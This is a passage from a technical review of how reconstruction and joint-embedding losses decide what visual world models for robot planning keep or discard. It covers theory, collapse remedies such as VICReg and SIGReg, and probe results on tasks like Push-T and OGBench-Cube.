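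Reconstruction can still capture the useful information by the end of training if the latent is big enough for both kinds of pattern. How big it has to be depends on the images. For images without backgrounds, Balestriero and LeCun found that reconstruction and classification agreed well even when the latent had only 20% as many dimensions as the image. For TinyImagenet, they agreed fully only when the latent was as large as the image. A block on a plain table is probably closer to the first case, and a busy street to the second. However, these tests all involve naming what is in a picture, and a robot also has to know where things are.

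The training task can also shift what an encoder learns towards useful features. Balestriero and LeCun show that hiding patches of an image and training a masked autoencoder to reconstruct it can have this effect, though the best patch size depends on the dataset. They also prove that adding Gaussian noise to a linear autoencoder's input has no such benefit for any task.

### When embeddings need less help than reconstruction

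Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, work out when each kind of loss discards noise. They study encoders that learn from views of an image, which are altered copies such as crops or recoloured versions. The reconstruction model receives one view and must output the original image. The embedding model receives two views and must give them similar embeddings. To prevent collapse, its embeddings must also have unit variance in every direction and no correlation between directions.

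All the networks are linear, so both problems have exact solutions. The data consist of $k$ signal components and some number of noise components, and the encoder has room for $k$. Each alteration adds random changes to the image. Let $v_i$ be the variance of component $i$ in the data and $u_i$ the variance that the alterations add to it. The fraction of the component that survives is

$$f_i = \frac{v_i}{v_i + u_i}.$$

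With unlimited data, the solutions reduce to two simple rules:

- The embedding model keeps the $k$ components with the largest $f_i$.
- The reconstruction model keeps the $k$ components with the largest $v_i f_i$.

Leaving out a large component increases the reconstruction model's error more than leaving out a small one. Size has no such effect in the embedding model, because the unit-variance rule rescales every component.

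Van Assel and colleagues use a parameter $\alpha$ for how well the alterations match the noise. At $\alpha = 0$ they don't target the noise at all, and as $\alpha$ grows they scramble it more and more. Take signal components with variance $v$, to which the alterations add variance $t$, and noise components with variance $b$, to which they add $\alpha^2 b$. Then $f_i$ is $v/(v+t)$ for the signal and $1/(1+\alpha^2)$ for the noise. The encoder keeps the signal and drops the noise when

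$$\alpha^2 > \frac{t}{v} \;\text{ (embedding)}, \qquad \alpha^2 > \frac{b\,(v+t)}{v^2} - 1 \;\text{ (reconstruction)}.$$

The noise variance $b$ appears only in the second condition. With $v = 1$ and $t = 0.5$, the smallest sufficient values of $\alpha$ are:

| Variance of the noise | Embedding | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 12.2 |

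The two conditions are equally strict when noise and signal have the same variance. If the noise is larger, embedding needs less well-chosen alterations. If it is smaller, reconstruction does, and with very weak noise it needs no help at all. (If the alterations also disturb the noise components in some general way, both values of $\alpha^2$ fall by the same amount.)

Below its threshold, a model keeps some of the noise however much data it has. But a model trained with labels eventually learns what to ignore from images that have the same label but different noise. Van Assel and colleagues prove that with enough data such a model reaches the right solution for any $\alpha$.

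They also tested larger, nonlinear networks on photographs with increasing damage, such as blur or pixelation. From the mildest to the most severe damage, a masked autoencoder lost 25.1% of its accuracy on average, compared with 10.5% for DINO and 12.4% for BYOL, two embedding methods. This fits the theory, but the methods differ in more than their prediction targets. For instance, BYOL used a different type of network from the other two.

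The embedding model's advantage comes with greater sensitivity to the choice of views. In *JEPA Learns What the Mask Leaves Unrecoverable*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) measured this by changing which parts of an image they hid during training. Accuracy varied across these choices by 25 percentage points when the targets were embeddings and by 7 when they were pixels. Hiding large blocks gave 64.3% accuracy, while hiding scattered patches gave 40.8%. When a frozen encoder computed the targets, the gap between blocks and scattered patches shrank from 19 points to 1.5. If the same is true for video, models with frozen encoders, such as DINO-WM, should be much less sensitive to this choice than models that learn their own targets.

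Van Assel and colleagues' proofs don't cover world models, which take their views from different times instead of from deliberate alterations. Their embedding model also has no actions or predictor. But the idea of a surviving fraction suggests what to expect. In Scardecchia and Yang's environment, the noise is fresh in each frame, so none of it survives into the next and a temporal loss drops it. A car that crosses the background at a steady speed survives almost completely, so the same loss doesn't train the model to drop it.

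### Which features a JEPA learns first

Littwin, Saremi and colleagues (2024), in *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features*, studied the order in which features are learned. They compare a JEPA with a masked autoencoder, again using linear networks, but this time the encoder has $L$ layers. Each feature appears in the input and in the target, which could be the current and next frames of a video. Two numbers describe it:

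- $\lambda$ is the covariance between its input and target values, which is large for features that vary a lot.
- $\rho$ is $\lambda$ divided by the feature's variance in the input. It is close to 1 if the feature carries over reliably and close to 0 if it is mostly noise.

If $w$ is the strength with which the encoder represents a feature, training changes it at the rates

$$\dot w_{\text{JEPA}} = \lambda\, w^{3-1/L} - \frac{\lambda}{\rho}\, w^3, \qquad \dot w_{\text{MAE}} = \lambda\, w^{2-1/L} - \frac{\lambda}{\rho}\, w^3,$$

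where MAE stands for masked autoencoder. The only difference is one exponent, but it has a big effect. Setting each rate to zero gives the final strength, $\rho^L$ for the JEPA and $\rho^{L/(L+1)}$ for the masked autoencoder. With five layers, this gives:

| Feature | JEPA | Masked autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable, $\rho = 0.9$ | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Noisy, $\rho = 0.5$ | 0.03 | 0.56 |

The JEPA represents the reliable feature 19 times as strongly as the noisy one, while the masked autoencoder's ratio is only 1.6. With a single layer, the JEPA's ratio would be only 1.8, so most of the effect comes from depth.

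A masked autoencoder and a JEPA can also learn the same features in different orders. Littwin and colleagues simulated data in which the features with the largest covariance were also the noisiest. The masked autoencoder learned the high-covariance features first, and the JEPA learned the features in the opposite order, starting with the most reliable. With very small initial weights, covariance still determines most of the timing in both models, but reliability has more effect on a JEPA's timing as its encoder gets deeper.

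This supports LeCun's claim that a JEPA can avoid unpredictable detail, and it may explain why JEPAs often need fewer training steps. But reliable features aren't necessarily useful. In Littwin and colleagues' model of video, $\rho$ is highest for features that change slowly and contain little noise. A motionless wall behind the robot is ideal by that standard, while the block, which jumps whenever the arm hits it, has a lower $\rho$. Littwin and colleagues acknowledge that JEPAs may be vulnerable to slow or misleading features.

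Their analysis also assumes that each feature helps to predict only itself, but a feature can help to predict others. For example, a traffic light's next colour may be hard to predict, so a JEPA might be expected to drop the light's colour, but the current colour helps to predict whether the cars will stop. Levy (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, argues that an encoder can keep such a feature because it helps to predict others. Levy confirmed in controlled experiments that unpredictable features can become better represented when they help to predict something else, so whether a JEPA drops a detail depends on everything else it has to predict.

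### How little a planner needs to know

Another line of theory concerns how much information a planner needs, rather than which information a loss tends to keep. If a planner needs very little, a model could in principle learn it from less data.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from the calculation that many planners repeat. Let $\pi$ be a policy and $v$ a function that gives each state a value. The planner updates that value by adding the immediate reward $r$ to the expected value of the next state $s'$, discounted by a factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1:

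$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s') \,\right].$$

Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and functions if this calculation gives the same result with both models for every policy and function in the set. A planner that uses only those policies and functions gets the same results from either model. If rewards in the environment with 100 noise numbers depend only on the signal, a model that predicts the signal correctly and the noise wrongly gives the same results as a perfect model for every function of the signal.

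The set of equivalent models shrinks as the planner has to handle more policies and functions. An environment with 100 states and four actions has 39,600 free transition probabilities. If the model has to predict the expected values of ten independent functions correctly under all four actions, Grimm and colleagues' bound leaves up to 36,000 of those probabilities free. If it has to do so for 100 independent functions, only the true model remains.

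The saving therefore depends on knowing the task in advance, which isn't possible for a robot that may receive any photograph as its goal. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) considers a model that must work for any task in an environment without randomness. The model's latents must then contain all the information about the state, and predicting the next latent must give the same result as encoding the next observation.

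Grimm and colleagues also prove that training a model to predict every transition as well as possible can fail to find a value-equivalent model, even when one is available. This can happen when the model is too small to represent everything, because training may make it less accurate about the block in order to predict the background better.

Value equivalence requires an exact match, which no trained network achieves. Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMDP*, prove a version that allows for errors. Their model has an encoder and two losses: one for the predicted reward and one for the predicted distribution of the next latent. Neither involves pixels. Let $L_R$ and $L_P$ be the largest errors of each kind over all states and actions, and let $K$ limit how fast values can change as the latent changes. The value that the model assigns to an action then differs from the true value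 by at most

$$\frac{L_R + \gamma K L_P}{1 - \gamma}.$$

For example, suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, so values can reach 100. If both errors are 0.01 and $K$ is 1, the model's values are wrong by at most 2. If $K$ is 10, they are wrong by at most 10.9. The small denominator reflects that errors can accumulate over about 100 steps.

A second theorem in the paper shows that if the reward and latent losses are both zero, states with different values under a policy the theorem covers must have different latents. The reward loss is essential because the latent loss alone would allow collapse. The guarantee holds only for the reward used in training, so it doesn't help with new goals either.

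The bound requires $K$ to be finite, and Gelada and colleagues ensure this by assuming that nearby states don't move apart too quickly. Contact can break this assumption, because a difference of millimetres in the arm's path can determine whether a block moves. Gelada and colleagues also prove a version that uses average errors over the states a policy visits, which is closer to what training measures. This version guarantees little about states outside that distribution, where a planner may well end up.

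### Results that count samples

None of these theorems specifies how many images or transitions a model needs. Van Assel and colleagues assume unlimited data when deriving their thresholds, and Littwin and colleagues do the same by using exact averages to calculate training time. Value equivalence concerns how many properties a model has to get right, and the *DeepMDP* bounds start from the model's errors but don't specify how much data it takes to make those errors small.

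Misra, Saran and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning*, do bound the number of samples. They assume a finite number $M$ of hidden states and images detailed enough to reveal which state produced them. An encoder learns from $n$ videos of $H$ frames each, without action labels. Afterwards it stays frozen while an agent learns a task. They compare two main ways to train it:

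- Forward modelling predicts a later image from the encoding of the current one, so its loss compares images.
- Temporal contrastive learning decides whether a second image comes from later in the same video or from a different video, so it never has to generate an image.

If the noise in the images is independent from frame to frame, both methods work. The probability that the encoder assigns an image to the wrong state is at most

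$$\frac{4M^3H^2}{\eta^2\beta}\sqrt{\frac{C}{n}}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the frequency of the rarest state in the videos, and $\beta$ measures how easily the training task separates the two most similar states. $C$ measures the complexity of the networks as the logarithm of the number of possible encoders and predictors, plus a term for the allowed chance of failure.

The number of videos needed grows with $C/\beta^2$. A network that predicts whole images generally has to be more complex than one that answers yes or no, so $C$ is larger for forward modelling. This is a version of the argument for embeddings. But $\beta$ is always at least as large for forward modelling, because the whole next image carries more information about the current state than a yes or no does. If forward modelling has 100 times the complexity but also ten times the $\beta$, the two methods need the same number of videos.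 The theory therefore doesn't imply that avoiding pixels always saves data.

These are also upper bounds, so a method may need far less data than its bound suggests. With ten equally common states, videos of 12 frames and $\beta = 0.5$, the formula requires more than $10^{18} \times C$ videos to guarantee an error below 10%. The bound can't be used to plan a dataset, but it shows which quantities matter and that a finite number of videos is enough. It also shows that once the encoder has been trained, the number of episodes the agent needs to learn a task doesn't depend on how complex the encoder is. Misra and colleagues have no such bound for autoencoders and leave the question open.

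### Distractors that are easy to predict

But predictable distractors, such as people walking past or cars driving by, can greatly increase the number of states the encoder has to represent. Misra and colleagues give the example of a screen that shows a grid of identical mazes, each with a moving figure. The agent controls only one figure, and a video without action labels doesn't show which one, so the encoder has to represent all of them. If each figure can be in 100 places, one maze has 100 states and a three-by-three grid has $10^{18}$.

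One theorem covers any method that learns a compact encoder from video alone and then freezes it. If the allowed reward loss is 0.01, any such encoder with up to about 16.8 million distinct outputs will exceed it in some environment. Neither more videos nor more practice at the task will help. With action labels, an agent could learn the same environments from a manageable amount of data.

Misra and colleagues then tested the methods on a grid-navigation task and two versions of a shooting game. They drew ten coloured diamonds over each image and moved them along fixed paths. Agents with contrastive encoders failed completely. Decoded images showed that these encoders had kept the diamonds and lost much of what the agent needed, presumably because the diamonds were enough to tell whether two images came from the same video. Agents with forward-modelling encoders still learned, though much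 less well in the navigation task, and their performance fell as the diamonds grew. When the diamonds jumped to random places at every step, forward modelling did almost as well as it did with no diamonds.

In this case, predicting images was more robust. An image loss covers the whole picture, so the encoder can't reduce it very far by following only the diamonds. Misra and colleagues prove that in some environments forward modelling finds the right states despite a little predictable noise, while contrastive learning fails with any amount of it.

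ACRO, which does use action labels, was the most reliable method in these tests. It trains the encoder to infer from a current and a later image which action the agent took. The diamonds don't help with this, so the encoder can leave them out. World models are usually trained with action labels too, but most take the action as an input and predict what happens next. Such a model can still lower its loss by encoding distractors that are easy to predict, so having action labels doesn't guarantee ACRO's result. ACRO's encoder could also leave out information needed for planning. For example, a pedestrian stepping into the road may be of little help in inferring which way the driver just turned the wheel, but a car that plans with the encoder needs it to represent the pedestrian.

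## What information embeddings lose

Researchers can use theory to predict which features a training loss will favour. They have also trained models that predict embeddings and tested what information the encoders keep. In the worst case, an encoder discards all information about the image. More often, it keeps most of the scene but omits details such as a moving ball or the angle of a gripper.

### Collapse and its remedies

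A collapsed encoder maps every image to the same vector, and a predictor that always outputs this vector has zero error. The model is useless for planning, though, because the goal photograph also maps to this vector, so the predicted distance to the goal is zero for every action sequence. Training can drift towards this solution because it adjusts both the predictor and the encoder that produces its targets.

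One remedy is to stop the prediction error from changing the target's encoder. The model then has two encoders. Training adjusts the first, with weights $\theta$, in the usual way. The second produces the targets, and its weights $\bar\theta$ slowly follow the first:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow m\,\bar\theta + (1-m)\,\theta.$$

*A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki, 2026) uses this method for still images and raises $m$ from 0.996 to 1 during training. At 0.996, the copy moves 0.4% of the way towards the first encoder at each step. Many JEPAs have trained successfully with such a copy, but an encoder that gives every input the same embedding still has zero error. Maes and colleagues point out that the procedure doesn't in general minimize any well-defined loss. The procedure also gives no direct control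 over how the embeddings are distributed.

*Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026) tests the slow copy without other protection. The encoder started as DINOv2 and kept training alongside a denoising predictor. On Push-T, the standard deviation of the target vectors fell from 1.00 to 0.18 within 10,000 steps. On a maze task it ended at 0.07, and by then all the patches of a frame had nearly the same vector. The training loss fell throughout. Denoising may make this model especially prone to collapse, since identical patches make it easy to tell the noise from the signal. The version meant for use adds a penalty for low variance and trains the encoder 50 to 500 times more slowly than the predictor. This leaves the copy's update rate, the penalty's weight and the encoder's learning rate to tune.

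DINO-WM's frozen encoder leaves no extra loss terms to balance, but training can't add anything that DINOv2 leaves out.

PLDM, the older embedding model that plans about as fast as LeWorldModel, trains its own encoder with a long list of penalties. In the version that Maes and colleagues used, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{var}} + \beta \mathcal{L}_{\text{cov}} + \gamma \mathcal{L}_{\text{time-sim}} + \zeta \mathcal{L}_{\text{time-var}} + \nu \mathcal{L}_{\text{time-cov}} + \mu \mathcal{L}_{\text{IDM}}.$$

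The variance and covariance terms come from VICReg, an earlier method for learning from images. If the embedding has $D$ entries, the variance term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{var}} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D} \max\left(0,\; 1 - \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(z_j)}\right),$$

where the variance is taken across a batch of different videos. A constant encoder has a variance of zero in every entry and receives the full penalty of 1. That isn't enough on its own, because an encoder could copy a single varying number into every entry. The covariance term penalizes entries that vary together.

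Within a single video, the next three terms keep the embeddings of consecutive frames close and apply the variance and covariance penalties over time. The last term trains a small network, an inverse dynamics model, to infer the action from two consecutive embeddings.

PLDM's loss terms have six weights, and trying every combination of ten values for each would take a million training runs. PLDM's developers had tuned the weights separately for each environment, but Maes and colleagues tried 256 combinations on Push-T and used the best one for every task. That combination gave zero weight to inverse dynamics and to covariance over time, so their PLDM results are for a model that was not trained to infer actions.

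LeWorldModel replaces all six terms with SIGReg. Let $h_1,\dots,h_N$ be the projections of $N$ embeddings onto one random direction. SIGReg computes

$$T = \int w(t)\,\left|\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} e^{i t h_n} - e^{-t^2/2}\right|^2 dt, \qquad \mathrm{SIGReg}(Z) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} T^{(m)},$$

where $M$ is the number of directions. The average inside the bars is the characteristic function of the projections, which describes their distribution completely. For a standard bell curve it equals $e^{-t^2/2}$. The function $w$ gives less weight to large values of $t$. If every embedding is zero, the average is 1 for every $t$, and at $t = 2$ the squared gap is $(1 - 0.135)^2 \approx 0.75$. If the projections follow a bell curve, the gap is close to zero. A theorem by Cramér and Wold justifies checking one direction at a time: if the projection onto every direction is a standard bell curve,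 the embeddings as a whole follow a standard Gaussian distribution.

LeWorldModel is much easier to tune because only the weight $\lambda$ has a large effect. On Push-T, the success rate stayed above 80% for $\lambda$ between 0.01 and 0.2 but dropped sharply at 0.5.

But SIGReg also forces the embeddings to spread evenly over 192 dimensions, even if very little in the scene varies. In Two-Room, a navigation task with two rooms and a door, the agent is a dot whose position takes two numbers to describe. LeWorldModel planned worse there than PLDM and DINO-WM, and Maes and colleagues suggest that this mismatch may be why. LeWorldModel's embeddings still contained the position, since probes could read it from them as accurately as from PLDM's.

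All of these remedies except freezing the encoder and inferring actions require embeddings to differ from one another without specifying what should make them differ. *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026) compares a slow target copy, VICReg and LeWorldModel on scenes with cups. None of the three collapsed, but all mixed tipped cups with upright ones in the embedding space.

### Slow features crowd out moving ones

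Suppose every video has a background of random noise that stays fixed from the first frame to the last and differs between videos. Sobal and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, consider an encoder that copies this noise and ignores everything else. If $s$ is the noise, then $E(x_t) = s$ in every frame, and the predictor only has to repeat its input. Each part of a VICReg loss is then zero:

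- The prediction error is zero because $s$ is the same in the next frame.
- The variance penalty is zero because $s$ differs between videos, as long as the noise is strong enough.
- The covariance penalty is zero because the noise values are independent of each other.

SIGReg doesn't rule out this encoder either. LeWorldModel applies SIGReg across different videos at each time step, and if the noise follows a standard Gaussian distribution, the embeddings do too. The encoder can therefore omit everything that moves and still have nearly the lowest possible loss.

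*H-JEPA* (2026) points out that this argument shows a bad encoder can have zero loss, but not that training will produce one. It also gives a reason to expect that training will. Contact and occlusion make it impossible to fully predict an object that the agent moves, so encoding the object leaves some prediction error, while encoding only the background leaves none.

Sobal and colleagues tested the idea on images of a dot moving around a small square. They trained each model on a million sequences of 17 frames, then trained a linear probe to recover the dot's position from the model's predicted latents. They also tested a reconstruction model, which predicts latents but compares images decoded from them with the recorded ones. When the noise changed in every frame, all methods worked, though only the reconstruction model needed retuning for stronger noise. When the noise stayed the same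 across frames, the JEPAs failed even after a search over 100 settings for each noise level, while the reconstruction model kept working until the noise was more than 1.5 times as bright as the dot.

A second experiment used three dots in separate colour channels. The actions moved one dot, unknown random steps moved another, and the third stayed still within each video. The table gives the typical error in each dot's position, where the image is one unit wide:

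| Training method | Dot moved by actions | Dot moved at random | Stationary dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| JEPA with VICReg | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
| JEPA with contrastive loss | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Inverse dynamics | 0.035 | 0.298 | 0.272 |
| Untrained encoder | 0.235 | 0.278 | 0.265 |

The JEPA with VICReg did no better than an untrained encoder on the dot that the agent controls. None of the methods could do well on the random dot, because the probe also had to locate it in predicted frames. Sobal and colleagues speculate that a JEPA trained on dashcam videos could learn the pattern of the clouds instead of the behaviour of other drivers.

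These models were small. In *MotionJEPA*, Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026) checked whether LeWorldModel has the same problem. They built three simple games and trained each model on ten million episodes. The agent controls the bats in Pong and the ball in Golf, where it has to steer the ball around moving obstacles, including bars. They used large nonlinear probes so that information would count as present even if it was hard to extract. An error of 1 means the probe did no better than guessing the average, and 0 means it recovered the feature perfectly.

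| Model | Pong: ball | Pong: bats | Pong: score | Golf: ball | Golf: bars | Golf: wood background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained encoder | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| LeWorldModel, default settings | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| LeWorldModel, tuned | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Sensorimotor World Model | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
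| MotionJEPA | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

With default settings, LeWorldModel's embedding of Pong retained the score but lost the ball and both bats. Tuning fixed most of this in Pong but not in Golf. The embedding has 192 numbers, and six are enough to describe either game apart from velocities, so lack of space can't explain the loss. Even an untrained encoder preserves most of what matters in Pong, so the information wasn't hard to find at the start either.

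In the third game, a dinosaur jumps over cacti. The probe's error for the dinosaur fell to about 0.1 early in LeWorldModel's training, then rose back to 1.0 by step 20,000. The encoder had learned to represent the dinosaur and then lost that information, but the training loss did not reflect this. A team that monitors only the loss would miss this failure, as it would miss the collapse in *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation*.

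Karmann and colleagues tested how much this matters for planning by replacing the plain backgrounds of LeWorldModel's four usual tasks with wood texture. Each video showed a different part of the texture, which stayed fixed throughout the video. With the texture, LeWorldModel succeeded in 4% of Push-T trials, compared with the 96% that Maes and colleagues report for the plain background. Its average success rate over the four textured tasks was 20%. The test didn't include a reconstruction model, so it doesn't show whether an image loss would have helped.

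The problem depends on how the backgrounds vary across the dataset. If every video shows the same table in the same laboratory, encoding the table can't satisfy a variance penalty or SIGReg, because the table doesn't vary. In a dataset from many kitchens, each kitchen has a different static background, which the encoder could use to satisfy either one. Collecting more varied videos usually makes a model more robust, but here it could make this failure more likely.

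### Inferring actions

An encoder can't ignore moving objects if its embeddings must contain enough information to infer which action the agent took. *Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) uses this requirement in place of SIGReg. It rules out a constant encoder, because an action can't be inferred from two identical vectors. With a similar loss term, the average success rate on Karmann and colleagues' wood backgrounds rose from 20% to 77%.

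But such an encoder may keep only what the agent controls. In the Golf game, Ivashkov and colleagues' model preserved the ball almost perfectly but lost the bars the ball has to avoid.

MotionJEPA subtracts each frame from the next and passes the difference image through a second encoder to get an embedding $d_t$. A small network must predict $d_t$ from the two ordinary embeddings $z_t$ and $z_{t+1}$, so these have to contain whatever changed between the frames. SIGReg applies to both kinds of embedding. The $d_t$ prediction loss uses no decoder or action labels, and the extra networks aren't needed after training. MotionJEPA's average success rate on wood backgrounds was 82%, and adding action inference raised it to 86%. All of these tests used a fixed camera. The method might help less when the camera moves, as it does on a car, because the difference image then also contains the background.

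Action inference also addresses predictions that barely depend on the action. A planner compares the predicted results of different actions, so it has little basis for choosing if those results are almost the same. *Delta-JEPA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which comes from a different group than Fast-JEPA, tested this in Two-Room. For 512 starting points, it changed only the last action and measured how far the predicted embedding moved from the prediction for no action. In a two-dimensional projection, LeWorldModel's average responses to different actions overlapped near zero. Delta-JEPA's were clearly separate, and larger actions generally moved its predictions further. The distances aren't comparable between the two models, because SIGReg fixes the scale of LeWorldModel's embeddings and nothing fixes the scale of Delta-JEPA's, but the overlap suggests that LeWorldModel's predictions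 distinguish actions poorly.

Delta-JEPA's loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert P(z_t,a_t) - z_{t+1}\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert D_a(z_{t+1} - z_t) - a_t\rVert^2.$$

The action decoder $D_a$ receives only the difference between two embeddings. (The full version infers five actions from the difference between embeddings five steps apart.) If $D_a$ received both embeddings, the encoder could encode clues about the action without representing the movement it caused. Using the difference instead of both embeddings raised success on Push-T from 76% to 89%, but only by one to four percentage points on the other three tasks.

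| Model | Two-Room | Reacher | Push-T | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLDM | 94% | 64% | 76% | 57% |
| LeWorldModel | 75% | 80% | 85% | 64% |
| Delta-JEPA | 100% | 81% | 89% | 79% |

This remedy also needs tuning. The model nearly collapsed without the action term and still performed poorly when the term had a weight of 0.1. The best weight on Push-T was 50.

### Details that matter but can't be predicted

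An embedding can also lose a feature because the feature's next value is unpredictable, even if the agent needs its current value. Pendharkar (2026) tested this case in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*. Each image is 12 by 12 pixels, with a 3-by-3 patch in the corner that is in one of two states. The patch changes at random, and the agent earns a reward only if its action matches the current state. The rest of the image is a moving pattern that is easy to predict.

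Pendharkar trained the same encoder with several losses and used a linear probe to read the state of the patch, where guessing would be right half the time:

| Training loss | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 100% |
| JEPA | 51% |
| JEPA whose predictor receives the action | 52% |
| JEPA with inverse dynamics, random actions | 52% |
| JEPA that also predicts reward | 100% |

A separate estimate of the information in the embeddings was also about zero for the three JEPAs trained without reward. Their embeddings still varied in about 40 independent directions, so they had not collapsed. Enlarging the embedding from 16 numbers to 1,024 raised the plain JEPA's accuracy only from 51% to 56%. When Pendharkar made the patch more predictable in a similar environment, the JEPA began to keep it, although the patch's importance for the reward had not changed.

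Reconstruction kept the patch only because it kept everything, including features that had no effect on reward. Predicting reward made the encoder more selective, and accuracy reached 77% with rewards for only 2% of the transitions. But predicting reward, like other uses of reward, doesn't help with new goals.

The experiment is close to a worst case for embeddings. The patch affects the reward but nothing else in the image, so it never helps predict another feature. A real traffic light also affects when the cars move, and Levy argues that this makes an encoder more likely to keep it.

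### What LeWorldModel keeps of a robot scene

OGBench-Cube, the task in which a simulated arm moves a cube, is a better test of fine detail than the games. Maes and colleagues trained probes to read physical quantities from each model's latents and measured the correlation between the probe's answers and the true values. Yaw is the angle of rotation around the vertical axis, and the end-effector is the hand at the end of the arm. These are the results for nonlinear probes:

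| Quantity | DINO-WM | PLDM | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube position | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| End-effector position | 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| Gripper state | 0.982 | 0.967 | 0.976 |
| End-effector yaw | 0.917 | 0.117 | 0.213 |
| Cube yaw | 0.304 | 0.106 | 0.164 |

All three models preserve positions almost perfectly. For the end-effector's yaw, the probe on LeWorldModel has a correlation of 0.213, so it explains less than 5% of the variation. LeWorldModel has therefore lost nearly all the information about yaw, while DINO-WM's features keep most of it. Maes and colleagues attribute DINO-WM's advantage to DINOv2's pretraining. Its latents are also almost 400 times as large as LeWorldModel's, which may help.

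However, an embedding of 192 numbers can hold the yaw. In *Is Forward Prediction Enough?*, Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) kept LeWorldModel's encoder and predictor but added a loss that trains each embedding to encode the robot's joint angles, gripper state, and hand position and orientation. The correlation for yaw rose to 0.98, from at most 0.11 for their ordinary LeWorldModel. Adding action inference didn't help. They found only 0.50 for DINOv2, so the result depends partly on how the probe reads the features. The robot's own sensors supply the labels for the added loss, so no separate labelling is needed, but the sensors don't measure the cube's orientation.

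Some embedding models retain orientation. When Zhang and colleagues trained PLDM with its official settings, probes recovered the end-effector's yaw with a correlation of 0.93 and the cube's with 0.90. They trained for 50 passes through the data instead of ten and didn't use the weights that Maes and colleagues had chosen on Push-T, but their experiments don't show which difference mattered. The results do show that the images contain the cube's yaw and that a model can learn it without an image loss. Comparisons of what embeddings lose therefore depend heavily on how the models were trained, even when the models have the same name.

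A good probe result for one quantity also doesn't guarantee a good result for another. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) points out that LeWorldModel's target is the embedding of a single frame, so probes for position can do well whether or not the model represents velocity. On OGBench-Cube, the correlation for joint velocity was only 0.39.

Decoding embeddings into images shows more directly what is missing. On Push-T, the images that Maes and colleagues decoded from LeWorldModel's predictions closely followed the agent and the block. On OGBench-Cube, they showed the scene's layout and the cube's movement, but the end-effector's angle drifted from its true value over longer rollouts. This agrees with the probe results. Scardecchia and Yang list similar cases, including earlier models whose decoders failed to recover background texture.

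Decoded images can make an embedding look more complete than it is. If the table is the same in every training image, a decoder can learn to draw it without using the embedding. The decoder can also draw a sharp gripper at the most common angle even if the embedding contains no information about the angle. Only details that vary between images and that the decoder gets right each time are evidence of what the encoder kept.

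Maes and colleagues also measured how LeWorldModel responds to impossible events, defining surprise as the gap between the predicted and the observed future. In one set of videos an object jumps to a random place, and in another it suddenly changes colour. LeWorldModel's surprise rose significantly after the jumps in all three environments tested. It rose less after the colour changes, and that increase wasn't statistically significant. PLDM and DINO-WM reacted significantly to both kinds of event in Two-Room and Push-T, but DINO-WM didn't react significantly to either in OGBench-Cube.

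LeWorldModel might keep colour in other datasets. If the block has the same colour in all the training videos, there is no variation in colour to encode. If the block were red in some videos and green in others, colour would stay fixed within each video and differ between them, and these losses tend to keep features of that kind.

### When a lost detail does harm

A planner can't recover a detail that the encoder has dropped. Suppose two camera images $x$ and $x'$ show the gripper at different angles but have the same embedding. Then for any action sequence, the rollouts start from the same vector, pass through the same predictions and end at the same cost:

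$$E(x) = E(x') \;\Longrightarrow\; C(a_0,\dots,a_{H-1} \mid x) = C(a_0,\dots,a_{H-1} \mid x').$$

The planner therefore chooses the same actions in both cases, even if those actions can work in only one. A longer search or a better predictor makes no difference. Adding a decoder doesn't help either, because it receives the same vector for both images and can't recover the angle. Similarly, if two goal photographs have the same embedding, the robot can't aim for one rather than the other.

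Other sensors can still give the planner information that the embedding loses. A robot's joint sensors, for example, measure the angle of its gripper, and the original DINO-WM uses such readings alongside the camera. There is usually no second source of information about the cube. Planning can also fail even when the embedding contains all the information it needs.

An embedding can drop a detail without harm if two images that differ only in that detail are equally good for every goal the robot will receive, and if every action has the same relevant effects in both. The grain of a wooden table meets both conditions. The cube's yaw meets the first if the goals depend only on the cube's position. But if a rotated cube slips out of the gripper, its yaw affects where it ends up, so the planner needs the yaw even though no goal depends on it.

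Losing the yaw seems to have done little harm on OGBench-Cube, where the task is to move a cube to a target position. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, PLDM kept the yaw of both the cube and the end-effector and had the lowest success rate, 57%, while Delta-JEPA lost nearly all of both and had the highest, 79%. An embedding that loses yaw would probably be inadequate for inserting a key or pouring from a cup.

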